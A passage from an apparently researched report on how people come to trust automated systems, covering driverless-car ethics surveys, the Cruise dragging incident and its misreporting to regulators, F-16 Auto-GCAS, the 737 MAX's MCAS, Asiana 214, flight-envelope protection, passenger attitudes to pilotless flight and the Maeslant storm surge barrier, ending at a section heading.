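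*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) reports that, among 460 people in China, 44% would buy a utilitarian car and 42% a "driver-oriented" one. That is no real difference, which seems to contradict the American surveys. But 77% would buy a hybrid that protects its owner whenever the owner is at risk, and counts lives only when all those at risk are pedestrians. In a conflict between owner and pedestrians, the hybrid does the same thing as the driver-oriented car. People may therefore have disliked the description of the driver-oriented car, which mentioned sacrificing pedestrians, more than the protection itself. Every participant also saw the hybrid last, which may have affected its score.

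Eleven of Sui's participants rejected the choice altogether and wanted cars that avoid such situations by driving more slowly or failing less often.

### Ordinary driving also distributes risk

Many critics of these surveys agree with those eleven. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a typical case, in which a child runs into the road near a tunnel and the car cannot stop in time but can swerve. To choose between deaths, the car would have to notice the child too late to brake but early enough to work out who would die on each path, which must be very rare. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that such cases seem unlikely and that their scenarios left out uncertainty. They reply that with millions of cars on the road, even unlikely events will happen, and that programmers have to decide beforehand what the car should do.

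*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) argues that cars distribute risk all the time through their speed, following distance and position on the road. It adds that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers.

Suppose a driverless car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a lorry approaches on its left. Moving left makes the cyclist safer and the passenger less safe. These invented figures give the expected number of serious injuries in 100 million such overtakes.

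| Car's position | Passenger | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Middle of the gap | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Close to the lorry | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A car that considered only its passenger would pass close to the cyclist. One that minimised total injuries would take the middle. One that made the worst-off person as safe as possible would pass close to the lorry, because nobody's figure would exceed 5.

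The car could also wait 20 seconds for the lorry to pass. Over 100 million overtakes, this might cut total injuries to 1.5, which is 6.5 fewer than taking the middle. Passengers would wait about 63 years in total, or roughly ten years for each injury prevented, and someone has to decide whether that is a good exchange. Most everyday conflicts are probably of this kind, between a passenger's time and a stranger's safety. The passenger notices the delay but never learns of any injury it prevented.

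Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that software may aim to reduce the number of injuries, but may not choose between people by age, sex or health. It also said that those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. In 2021, Germany put the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into law. However, *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* cites an analysis of more than 40 million judgements, which found that people generally prefer cars to endanger older people rather than younger ones.

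In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 non-binding recommendations, asking manufacturers to share risk fairly and take extra care around vulnerable road users. Neither the German rules nor the European recommendations specify how many seconds a vehicle should delay its passenger to make a cyclist safer, so manufacturers still have to choose that number.

### When the company's interests differ from its users'

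Companies and passengers both want to avoid crashes, but companies also have to sell their product. Passengers notice a hesitant ride more easily than a small increase in danger, so a company may gain more customers by making its cars smoother than by making them safer. Putting customers' safety ahead of other people's can also help sales. Sui reports that Mercedes-Benz was criticised after saying that its automated cars would put their occupants first. Commercial pressure is also part of the history of Boeing's 737 MAX and Tesla's driver assistance.

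Interests can also conflict over how soon to deploy. A company that launches early gains revenue and market share, but passengers and bystanders bear much of the risk if it has tested too little. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the street. The next day, the director of California's Department of Motor Vehicles was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the company's fleet.

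The company also usually holds the best evidence about a crash. If it withholds that evidence, passengers lack the record they need to judge the car, and regulators cannot easily correct the mistake.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side collision and did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. The most detailed account of the crash comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

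Early news stories left out the Nissan and blamed the Cruise car. Cruise's managers became preoccupied with correcting this and showed journalists a video that left out the dragging. They were still using it the next afternoon, hours after they had obtained the full video.

An engineer reported the dragging to colleagues at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew about it before the main meetings with officials. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the dragging as the "biggest issue". Cruise still planned to play the full 45-second video without comment and wait for questions.

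| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | The video kept cutting out, and nobody mentioned the dragging | Received it that afternoon |
| DMV, which issued Cruise's driverless permit | Most Cruise staff present recalled playing the full video, with glitches, but the DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped | Received it ten days later |
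| CPUC, which regulates passenger services | A Cruise employee left out the dragging on the phone; he says he offered to show the video, and the CPUC's analyst says he didn't | Received it on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Cruise played the full video several times, and officials asked why the car had moved again | Saw it that afternoon |

The city officials noticed the second movement as soon as they could see it clearly. The other agencies would probably have asked about it too, so the plan to show the video without explanation failed in the meetings where the video did not play properly.

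Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add the dragging. In a second report, on 10 October, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

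Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them. Cruise and GM had commissioned the investigation, and the firm did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission makes it hard to blame the whole affair on a bad internet connection, but it concerns the written report and does not prove that every employee who briefed officials meant to deceive them.

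The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, the day GM announced its quarterly earnings (Fortune, 2024). Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles for a software fix and cut 24% of its staff. It also reportedly settled with the injured woman (ABC7 News, *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident*, 2024).

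Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case. A CPUC judge asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days before it disclosed the full details, and Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid that total, $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer oversight. According to NHTSA's order, Cruise also had to amend four reports on other crashes. In the criminal case, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and could be prosecuted if it broke the agreement within three years.

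In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (GM, 2024). It did not mention the crash. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, less than one day of those savings. For a company of this size, the threat of losing its permit was therefore probably a much stronger incentive than the fines.

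### How law can bring interests closer together

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm if the company expects to pay for that harm. Suppose a software fault will cause $30 million of injuries unless the company spends $20 million on a repair. If the injured people have a 50% chance of proving that the software was to blame, the company expects to pay $15 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. If access to the crash data raises their chance to 80%, the company expects to pay $24 million, and the repair is cheaper. Liability is therefore better at preventing harm when the company cannot withhold the evidence.

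Mandatory reporting gives regulators some of that evidence, and independent investigators can check it. The rules differ between places:

| | Liability | Crash reporting | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly state law; injured people usually have to prove negligence or a defect | NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles; in June 2025 it extended the deadline for the most serious ones from one day to five | NHTSA can order recalls; the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates selected crashes but cannot punish anyone |
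| Great Britain | Under a 2018 law, the insurer of an insured self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then claim from whoever was at fault | A 2024 law makes it a crime for authorised companies to falsify or withhold safety information | The 2024 law provides for inspectors who look for causes without assigning blame |
| European Union | A 2024 directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose evidence | Rules from 2022 require makers of fully automated vehicles to report safety-critical incidents | Member states run their own investigations |

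Much of the British law of 2024 depends on detailed regulations, which the government planned to complete in 2027. The European directive comes closest to addressing the problem in the example, because a manufacturer can lose the case for withholding its data.

Severe penalties can also tempt a company to hide what it knows if it thinks it won't be caught. Investigators who do not assign blame may learn more from employees. But these investigators depend on regulators or courts to make companies act on their findings, so blame-free investigation works best alongside penalties for concealment.

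### Real and perceived alignment

These laws may change what companies do without changing what passengers believe about those companies. In the first survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, 67% of people expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise deaths. This result is evidence of people's beliefs about the industry, not of how any company's software works.

Companies can also influence such beliefs directly. On the day of its suspension, Cruise published a blog post saying it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The CPUC, which did not receive that video until 19 October, called the post misleading. A reader who believed the post could have come to trust Cruise more because of conduct that regulators later punished.

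Better evidence of real alignment comes from what a company does when safety or honesty costs it money, such as recalling its fleet before anyone forces it to. Even then, outsiders need to know whether the cars became safer. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report its crashes, mileage, important software updates and traffic violations. Regulators could use the mileage to calculate how often the cars crashed and compare the rate before and after an update, without relying on the company's own assessment.

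## When do pilots and air passengers trust flight automation?

Passengers in a driverless car judge it largely from the records its company releases. Pilots are better placed to judge automation because they study their aircraft's systems, practise failures in simulators and can usually disconnect an autopilot with one thumb. Even so, F-16 pilots resisted an automated system that has since saved some of their lives, and in 2018 the crew of a Boeing 737 MAX struggled to counteract software that nobody had told them about.

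### How an F-16 avoids the ground by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A tight turn can make a pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain, and a busy or disoriented pilot may not notice the ground approaching. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014, takes control when a crash is imminent. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

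1. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path, using a model of how the jet would perform in an emergency recovery.
3. It builds a profile of the ground near that path.
4. It compares the path with the profile, leaving a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the model.
5. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal. It then hands back control.

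Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g in 2016. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, was in another aircraft and could only call "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the software had saved it until they watched the cockpit recording.

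### Why the system waits until the last moment

The engineers gave Auto-GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. To do no harm, it must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed what the jet and pilot can withstand. To avoid impeding pilots, it must not interfere while they fly low, attack targets or keep close formation.

Ranking collision avoidance last among Auto-GCAS's priorities makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and then it protects nobody. The engineers designed it to prevent about 98% of the ground collisions in past accident records. If pilots left it on for 95% of their flying, and crashes were equally likely with it on or off, it would prevent about 93% of them. A version that pulled up earlier might prevent 99.5% of crashes when it was on. But if nuisance activations led pilots to switch it off for a fifth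 of their flying, it would prevent only about 80% overall.

To find out what pilots considered a nuisance, researchers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 375 metres in that time.

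This result ruled out a system that only gave warnings. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning would come at least half a second too early to be acceptable. The engineers could meet the 1.5-second limit only by letting the software fly the recovery, which removed the pilot's reaction time.

The 1.5 seconds also had to cover every error in the map, the navigation and the predicted manoeuvre. If those errors had added up to more than 1.5 seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between a system that annoyed pilots and one that could let aircraft hit the ground.

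### From resistance to trust

Pilots met Auto-GCAS with "fierce resistance", according to Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). The Air Force also held it back. The system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on an analysis that left out how many hours its aircraft flew. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and doctor, reviewed the figures in 2003 and concluded that the system addressed more than three-quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft.

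Some decision-makers also believed that good pilots do not crash. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report hearing the view that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters of Auto-GCAS therefore promoted it as a combat advantage as well as a safety device.

To find out what changed pilots' minds, Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of the system (*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The pilots cared most about its ability to avoid false alarms. They also valued its reliability, its use of a manoeuvre they already knew, and two arrowheads on the cockpit display that moved together as a recovery approached. The arrowheads showed pilots what the system was about to do, which is evidence about process in Lee and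 See's terms.

Purpose may have mattered too. Koltai and colleagues interviewed test pilots in the same project and found that some trusted Auto-GCAS more, before they had flown with it, because they thought highly of the team that built it. In an interview with Air University, Lyons contrasted Auto-GCAS with the cartoon paper clip that once interrupted people using office software and had, Lyons said, "zero shared intent with its users". A system that never interrupts an attack run probably does seem to share the pilot's goals, but it is also a better system, so these interviews, like the driving experiments, cannot separate the effect of perceived alignment from that of performance.

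Koltai and colleagues also asked the test pilots to mark their position on a graph of trust against capability like Lee and See's. Most of the eleven who did so began well below the diagonal, the line where trust matches capability, and ended slightly below it, which the researchers attribute to the "healthy skepticism" that test pilots learn in training. The engineers in Niedober and colleagues' study gave similar answers. However, the pilots estimated both the system's capability and their own trust in it, so a pilot who greatly overestimated Auto-GCAS could still have put a mark on the diagonal.

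Test pilots are also an unusual group. These 15 had helped develop the system and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it. The best evidence on ordinary pilots comes from *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, in which Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Most accepted the system and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved increased their trust, and the pilots tended to blame faults on hardware. They said an activation did not damage a colleague's reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

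Such reports matter because few pilots learn about the system from their own emergencies. In an early survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation. The rest had to rely on training, test results, cockpit recordings and other pilots' stories.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, these results support only an upper limit of about 1 in 560 on the failure rate, and only if the tests resembled real emergencies. The 98% design figure is the share of past crashes that the system could have prevented, not a success rate from these tests.

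By May 2016, the Air Force had counted four Auto-GCAS saves. Lockheed Martin, which sells the system, now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Its head in Israel said "at least" that many when announcing a contract to equip Israel's F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That already exceeds the ten pilots the Air Force had expected to save over the F-16's remaining service life. Although the latest count comes from the seller, a save is fairly easy to verify when a recording shows an unconscious pilot. The US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

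The success of Auto-GCAS could lead pilots to overtrust it. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having the system would change how they flew, and one pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower. The arrowheads might encourage this, since pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Test pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default. Other pilots thought that the system would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves, which could lead to disuse.

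Auto-GCAS can also fail when a pilot needs it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff in South Korea in 2023. Within half a minute, the failure had disabled the navigation system and Auto-GCAS. A pilot who counted on Auto-GCAS to work would have lost it just as flying became much harder.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that could move the aircraft without a command from the pilots. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

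On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

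On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Because of the false reading, MCAS, an automated flight control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

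The crew could neither trust nor distrust MCAS, because they did not know it existed. Newser reported that it was in neither the flight manual nor their training. They trusted the aircraft as a whole, or perhaps had what Luhmann called confidence in it, because they had never had reason to consider that it might contain such a system. They also had to handle several other alerts triggered by the same faulty sensor.

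| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | The aircraft's position and motion, and a terrain map | One angle-of-attack sensor, with checks on the flaps and autopilot |
| After it acts | Returns control once the danger has passed | Could act again after the pilot's correction |
| What pilots knew | Pilots learned about it and could see a recovery approaching | Boeing left it out of their manuals |
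| How pilots could stop it | An override | Switches that interrupted it, or a separate pair that cut power to the stabiliser |

The night before the Lion Air crash in the last row, another of the airline's crews had met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the stabiliser trim motors and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and use this existing procedure. But according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. The earlier Lion Air crew also left important details out of their report, so the airline kept the aircraft in service.

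Indonesia's investigators attributed the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 to several causes. Bellamy (2019) summarises their 89 findings as a misaligned sensor, poor reporting and pilot training, flaws in the design of MCAS, and failures in regulators' oversight of its certification. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. AVweb's *Lion Air* notes that the investigators also criticised the crew for cooperating poorly under the pressure of so many alerts.

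Five months later, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar malfunction, killing all 157 people on board, and regulators grounded the fleet, as HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* recounts. By then, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, but telling pilots about the system was not enough to make it safe. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

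Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. If regulators had decided that the MAX handled differently from earlier 737s, they might have required simulator training for pilots, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about MCAS. Unlike the airline pilots, the people who made these decisions were not on the planes that crashed.

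The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column. Pilots also have to practise in a simulator.

### A mode the crew misunderstood

Pilots can know all about a system and still be wrong about what it is doing at a given moment. Modern autopilots have many modes, and the same lever may do different things in each. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is mistaken about which mode the automation is in or how it is behaving.

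On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was still training on the 777 and found that the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend towards an altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

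The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, was still on, but in this mode pulling the levers back made it stop controlling the speed. The pilot expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have in most other modes.

The aircraft slowed from its target of 137 knots to 103. None of the three pilots in the cockpit corrected the speed in time, and the tail struck a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor airspeed, but also criticised the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained it. An FAA test pilot had been surprised by similar behaviour in the Boeing 787.

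The pilot's trust in the autothrottle was justified in most of its modes but not in the one in use. Lee and See would call this a lack of functional specificity. More experience with the other modes could have made the pilot's trust stronger without making it more accurate. An obvious cockpit indication that the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed might have helped more.

### Should software be able to overrule the pilot?

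Flight-envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. Airbus and Boeing have traditionally disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to exceed those limits.

Since the A320 in the 1980s, Airbus's airliners have normally enforced hard limits. Even if the pilot pushes the sidestick fully to one side, the aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees. The limits also prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or pulling more than 2.5 g. If enough sensors or computers fail, these protections switch off. Boeing's 777 and 787 use soft limits instead. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

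Hard limits let a frightened pilot pull back as far as possible without judging where a stall begins. Supporters of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice the design limit, and landed the damaged aircraft safely, though a gentler recovery might also have worked.

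Both sides can cite the Airbus A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, pulled the sidestick fully back just before the plane touched the water. US investigators found that the software let him do this without risking a stall, but that it also held the nose slightly lower than he commanded, which may have made the impact harder.

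Hard limits depend on accurate data, as MCAS did. In 2008, one of three units that supplied flight data to a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false angle-of-attack readings. The software twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had backup units, but a flaw in the program that compared them let some false readings through. Adding sensors therefore makes a system safer only if the software can identify false readings.

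Accident records do not settle the argument, because the two companies' aircraft also differ in age, routes and operators. Auto-GCAS is a compromise. Its software takes control only when the pilot has almost no time left to act, and a conscious pilot can override it. This approach suits preventing a crash into a mountain, where the right action is nearly always to pull up. It is less suited to a stall at low altitude, because the software must correctly identify that the stall is real.

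### What passengers think the autopilot does

Passengers seldom know which mode an aircraft is in, or how little of a typical flight the pilots fly by hand. In *From Fear to Trust*, Wynns and Amir asked 885 people how safe they would feel in 12 situations involving air travel. One group read that a human pilot was flying, another read that an autopilot was, and a third read nothing about who was in control. Mentioning an autopilot made people uneasy in some situations, particularly landings at night or in fog.

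In two later, larger experiments, 2,431 people in all responded to a description of an airliner landing at night in fog. They felt less safe when the description mentioned an autopilot. Their general anxiety, education and experience of flying did not detectably change this effect.

Passengers trusted the automation least in poor visibility, where it has one of its clearest advantages. This is close to the reverse of good calibration. In the thickest fog in which airliners may land, crews usually have to let the autopilot land the plane, because they would see the runway too late to do it by hand.

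Participants may have been judging the pilots rather than the autopilot. In a fourth experiment, with 1,208 people, Wynns and Amir described the landing as the work of a human-automation team. People felt safer with this description than with one that mentioned only an autopilot, and they worried less that the pilots were not paying attention. Multiplying the description's effect on this worry by the worry's effect on the safety rating gives an indirect effect of about 0.16, which looks modest. The analysis cannot prove that less worry made people feel safer.

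The team description probably made passengers' trust more accurate as well as higher, because pilots do supervise automatic landings. But an airline whose crews supervised badly could mislead people with the same words. The passengers' worry is also reasonable, since three pilots on Asiana 214 let the plane's speed fall too far.

### Flying with no pilot on board

In *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018) asked 161 Americans and 137 Indians to imagine an airliner with nobody in the cockpit and a pilot on the ground who could take over in an emergency. Participants rated their willingness to fly in 12 combinations of weather, wind and distance, on a scale from −3 to +3.

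Americans were generally unwilling except in perfect conditions. Indians were generally willing except in the worst conditions, snow and strong wind on a long flight. They were more willing than Americans in all 12 conditions. Ragbir and colleagues suggest that India's more collectivist culture may make people more willing to trust automation, but they did not measure participants' collectivism. The participants came from an online job site and may not represent either country. Americans and Indians may also use rating scales differently.

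The answers are consistent with people adjusting their trust to the conditions, but they may reflect the weather more than the automation. Many people would rather not fly through snow and strong wind with anyone at the controls, and the experiment had no comparison flight with pilots on board. When asked about an autopilot's drawbacks, Americans and Indians both wrote mainly about having no human on board in an emergency. Both saw less human error and fatigue as its main advantage.

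Emotions may account for some of the reluctance. *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration* (Rice and Winter, 2015) reports two experiments in which anger, fear and happiness helped explain why people's willingness to fly depended on who was piloting the aircraft and from where. Safety statistics might reduce fear, but they may not reduce anger if people think an airline is removing pilots to save money.

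People may be becoming more willing to fly without a pilot. *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) cites a 2003 survey in which 10.5% of people would fly in an airliner without a pilot, and a 2015 survey in which 34.8% were more likely than not to do so. The surveys used different questions and groups of people, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is real. In the NASA air-taxi study, a lone remote pilot put people off more than automation with a human monitor did, which suggests that the exact arrangement also matters.

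### One pilot instead of two

Aircraft makers would probably remove one pilot from the cockpit before removing both, and they have studied two ways to fly with one. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board.

Stewart and Harris held four focus groups in Britain with 18 people. Nine said they would fly with a single pilot, six said they would not, and three were unsure. Many worried that the pilot might fall ill or make a mistake that a colleague would have caught. Every group brought up the Germanwings crash. One participant had seen the film about Sullenberger's landing and took it as evidence that humans need to be able to override automated systems, but the aircraft in that film was an Airbus, which has hard limits that pilots cannot normally override.

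Some participants would accept a single pilot for a cheaper ticket. Stewart and Harris cite an estimate that single-pilot flights could save airlines up to $60 billion a year, at a time when their profit was about $7.54 per passenger. Airlines therefore have a strong reason to want these flights, but they would have to show that the savings did not make flying less safe. Participants asked for safety records and test results.

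Regulators remain unconvinced. A study of both arrangements for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported in 2025 that researchers could not adequately show that, with current cockpits, even one pilot alone in the cruise would be as safe as two. The researchers were concerned about fatigue, illness, the loss of cross-checking, and how well a resting pilot would perform after being woken suddenly. In the United States, FAA rules require at least two pilots on airline flights. In 2018, Congress considered a proposal to support research on single-pilot cargo aircraft but left it out of the final law.

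The technology is further ahead in small aircraft. In 2020, the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land if the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It first completed a landing in a real emergency in December 2025, near Denver, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. The system had turned on automatically, although both pilots were conscious. According to the aircraft's operator, they considered the icy, mountainous conditions and decided to leave it on while they watched. They could have taken over, unlike a passenger whose pilot is unconscious.

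No one on board a pilotless air taxi has that option. China has gone furthest, approving the design of EHang's two-seat pilotless aircraft in 2023 and allowing two companies to carry paying passengers in it in 2025. In the United States, Wisk, which Boeing owns, first flew its four-seat pilotless air taxi in December 2025 and is seeking the FAA's approval. The FAA's and the European Union's 2024 rules for air taxis cover aircraft with a pilot on board. Stewart and Harris report that passengers want to see pilotless cargo aircraft fly safely for a long time first, which would give regulators and passengers a record to judge.

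## How is trust established in automatic flood barriers, buildings, railways and construction machines?

An operator can fly a pilotless aircraft with cargo for years before it carries people. Engineers can close a storm surge barrier for a test in calm weather, but a dangerous storm may come only once or twice in a generation, so they judge the barrier mainly by calculation.

Most of the evidence on barriers and buildings concerns engineering assurance, the work of showing that a machine is trustworthy enough to use, and does not measure anyone's trust. On railways and building sites, researchers have also questioned the people who work with the machines.

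### How the Maeslant barrier closes

The Maeslant barrier stands near the mouth of the New Waterway, the canal that links the port of Rotterdam to the North Sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can pass. The barrier protects about two million people, according to *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025).

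Three computer systems divide the work, as Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*:

- **BOS** decides whether and when to close or open the barrier.
- **BESW** runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, which make the gates float and sink.
- **BESL** drives the locomobile, a machine that pushes each gate into the river and pulls it back.

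BOS combines weather forecasts, water levels and the condition of the barrier. The barrier closes when water is forecast to rise more than 3 metres above the national reference level (roughly mean sea level) at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres above it at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency that runs the barrier.

BOS has to act on a forecast because ships need hours of warning and the gates can take up to two hours to sink. Forecasts can be wrong, so engineers set the closing level below the level at which the dikes would fail. Mooyaart (2025) explains in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* that this margin also allows for river water, which collects behind the closed gates.

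The timing therefore depends on the Rhine's flow. BOS can wait until the sea reaches 2 metres when the flow is normal, but if it exceeds 6,000 cubic metres a second, BOS closes the barrier at slack water, the short pause before the tide turns. Closing then leaves more room behind the gates for river water.

BESW then floods the docks and opens their doors once the water inside is level with the river. The locomobiles push the floating gates out, and valves let water into the gates' compartments until the gates sink onto a sill on the riverbed. BESW has to distribute this water carefully, because a badly balanced gate would tilt. BESW pumps the water out again to reopen the barrier.

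### Why a computer gives the order

The original specification allowed the barrier to fail to close no more than once in 1,000 requests. Mooyaart reports that the contractor chose fully automatic closure to meet this limit because it would avoid human error. A person would rarely have to make the decision, possibly at night, and it would mean stopping traffic at one of the world's busiest ports based on a forecast. They might wait for another forecast before acting. The computer follows rules that engineers wrote years before the storm, when they had time to check each other's work.

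Rijkswaterstaat still sends a team to the barrier whenever a closure is likely. The team watches the automatic process and may intervene if BOS fails or seems about to make a wrong decision. Its members have to judge how much to trust BOS, which is difficult. They may miss a mistake if they trust it too much or interrupt a correct closure if they trust it too little.

They also get little practice. In *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman note that the barrier is complex, unique and seldom used, and that Rijkswaterstaat struggles to recruit and keep young technical staff. They helped to build a digital twin, a computer model that replays closures from recorded data. Most of the organisation that manages the barrier was enthusiastic about the prototype, but its hands-on technicians were more reserved. This is rare evidence of staff attitudes, though it concerns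 the simulator rather than the barrier.

### The first automatic closure in a storm

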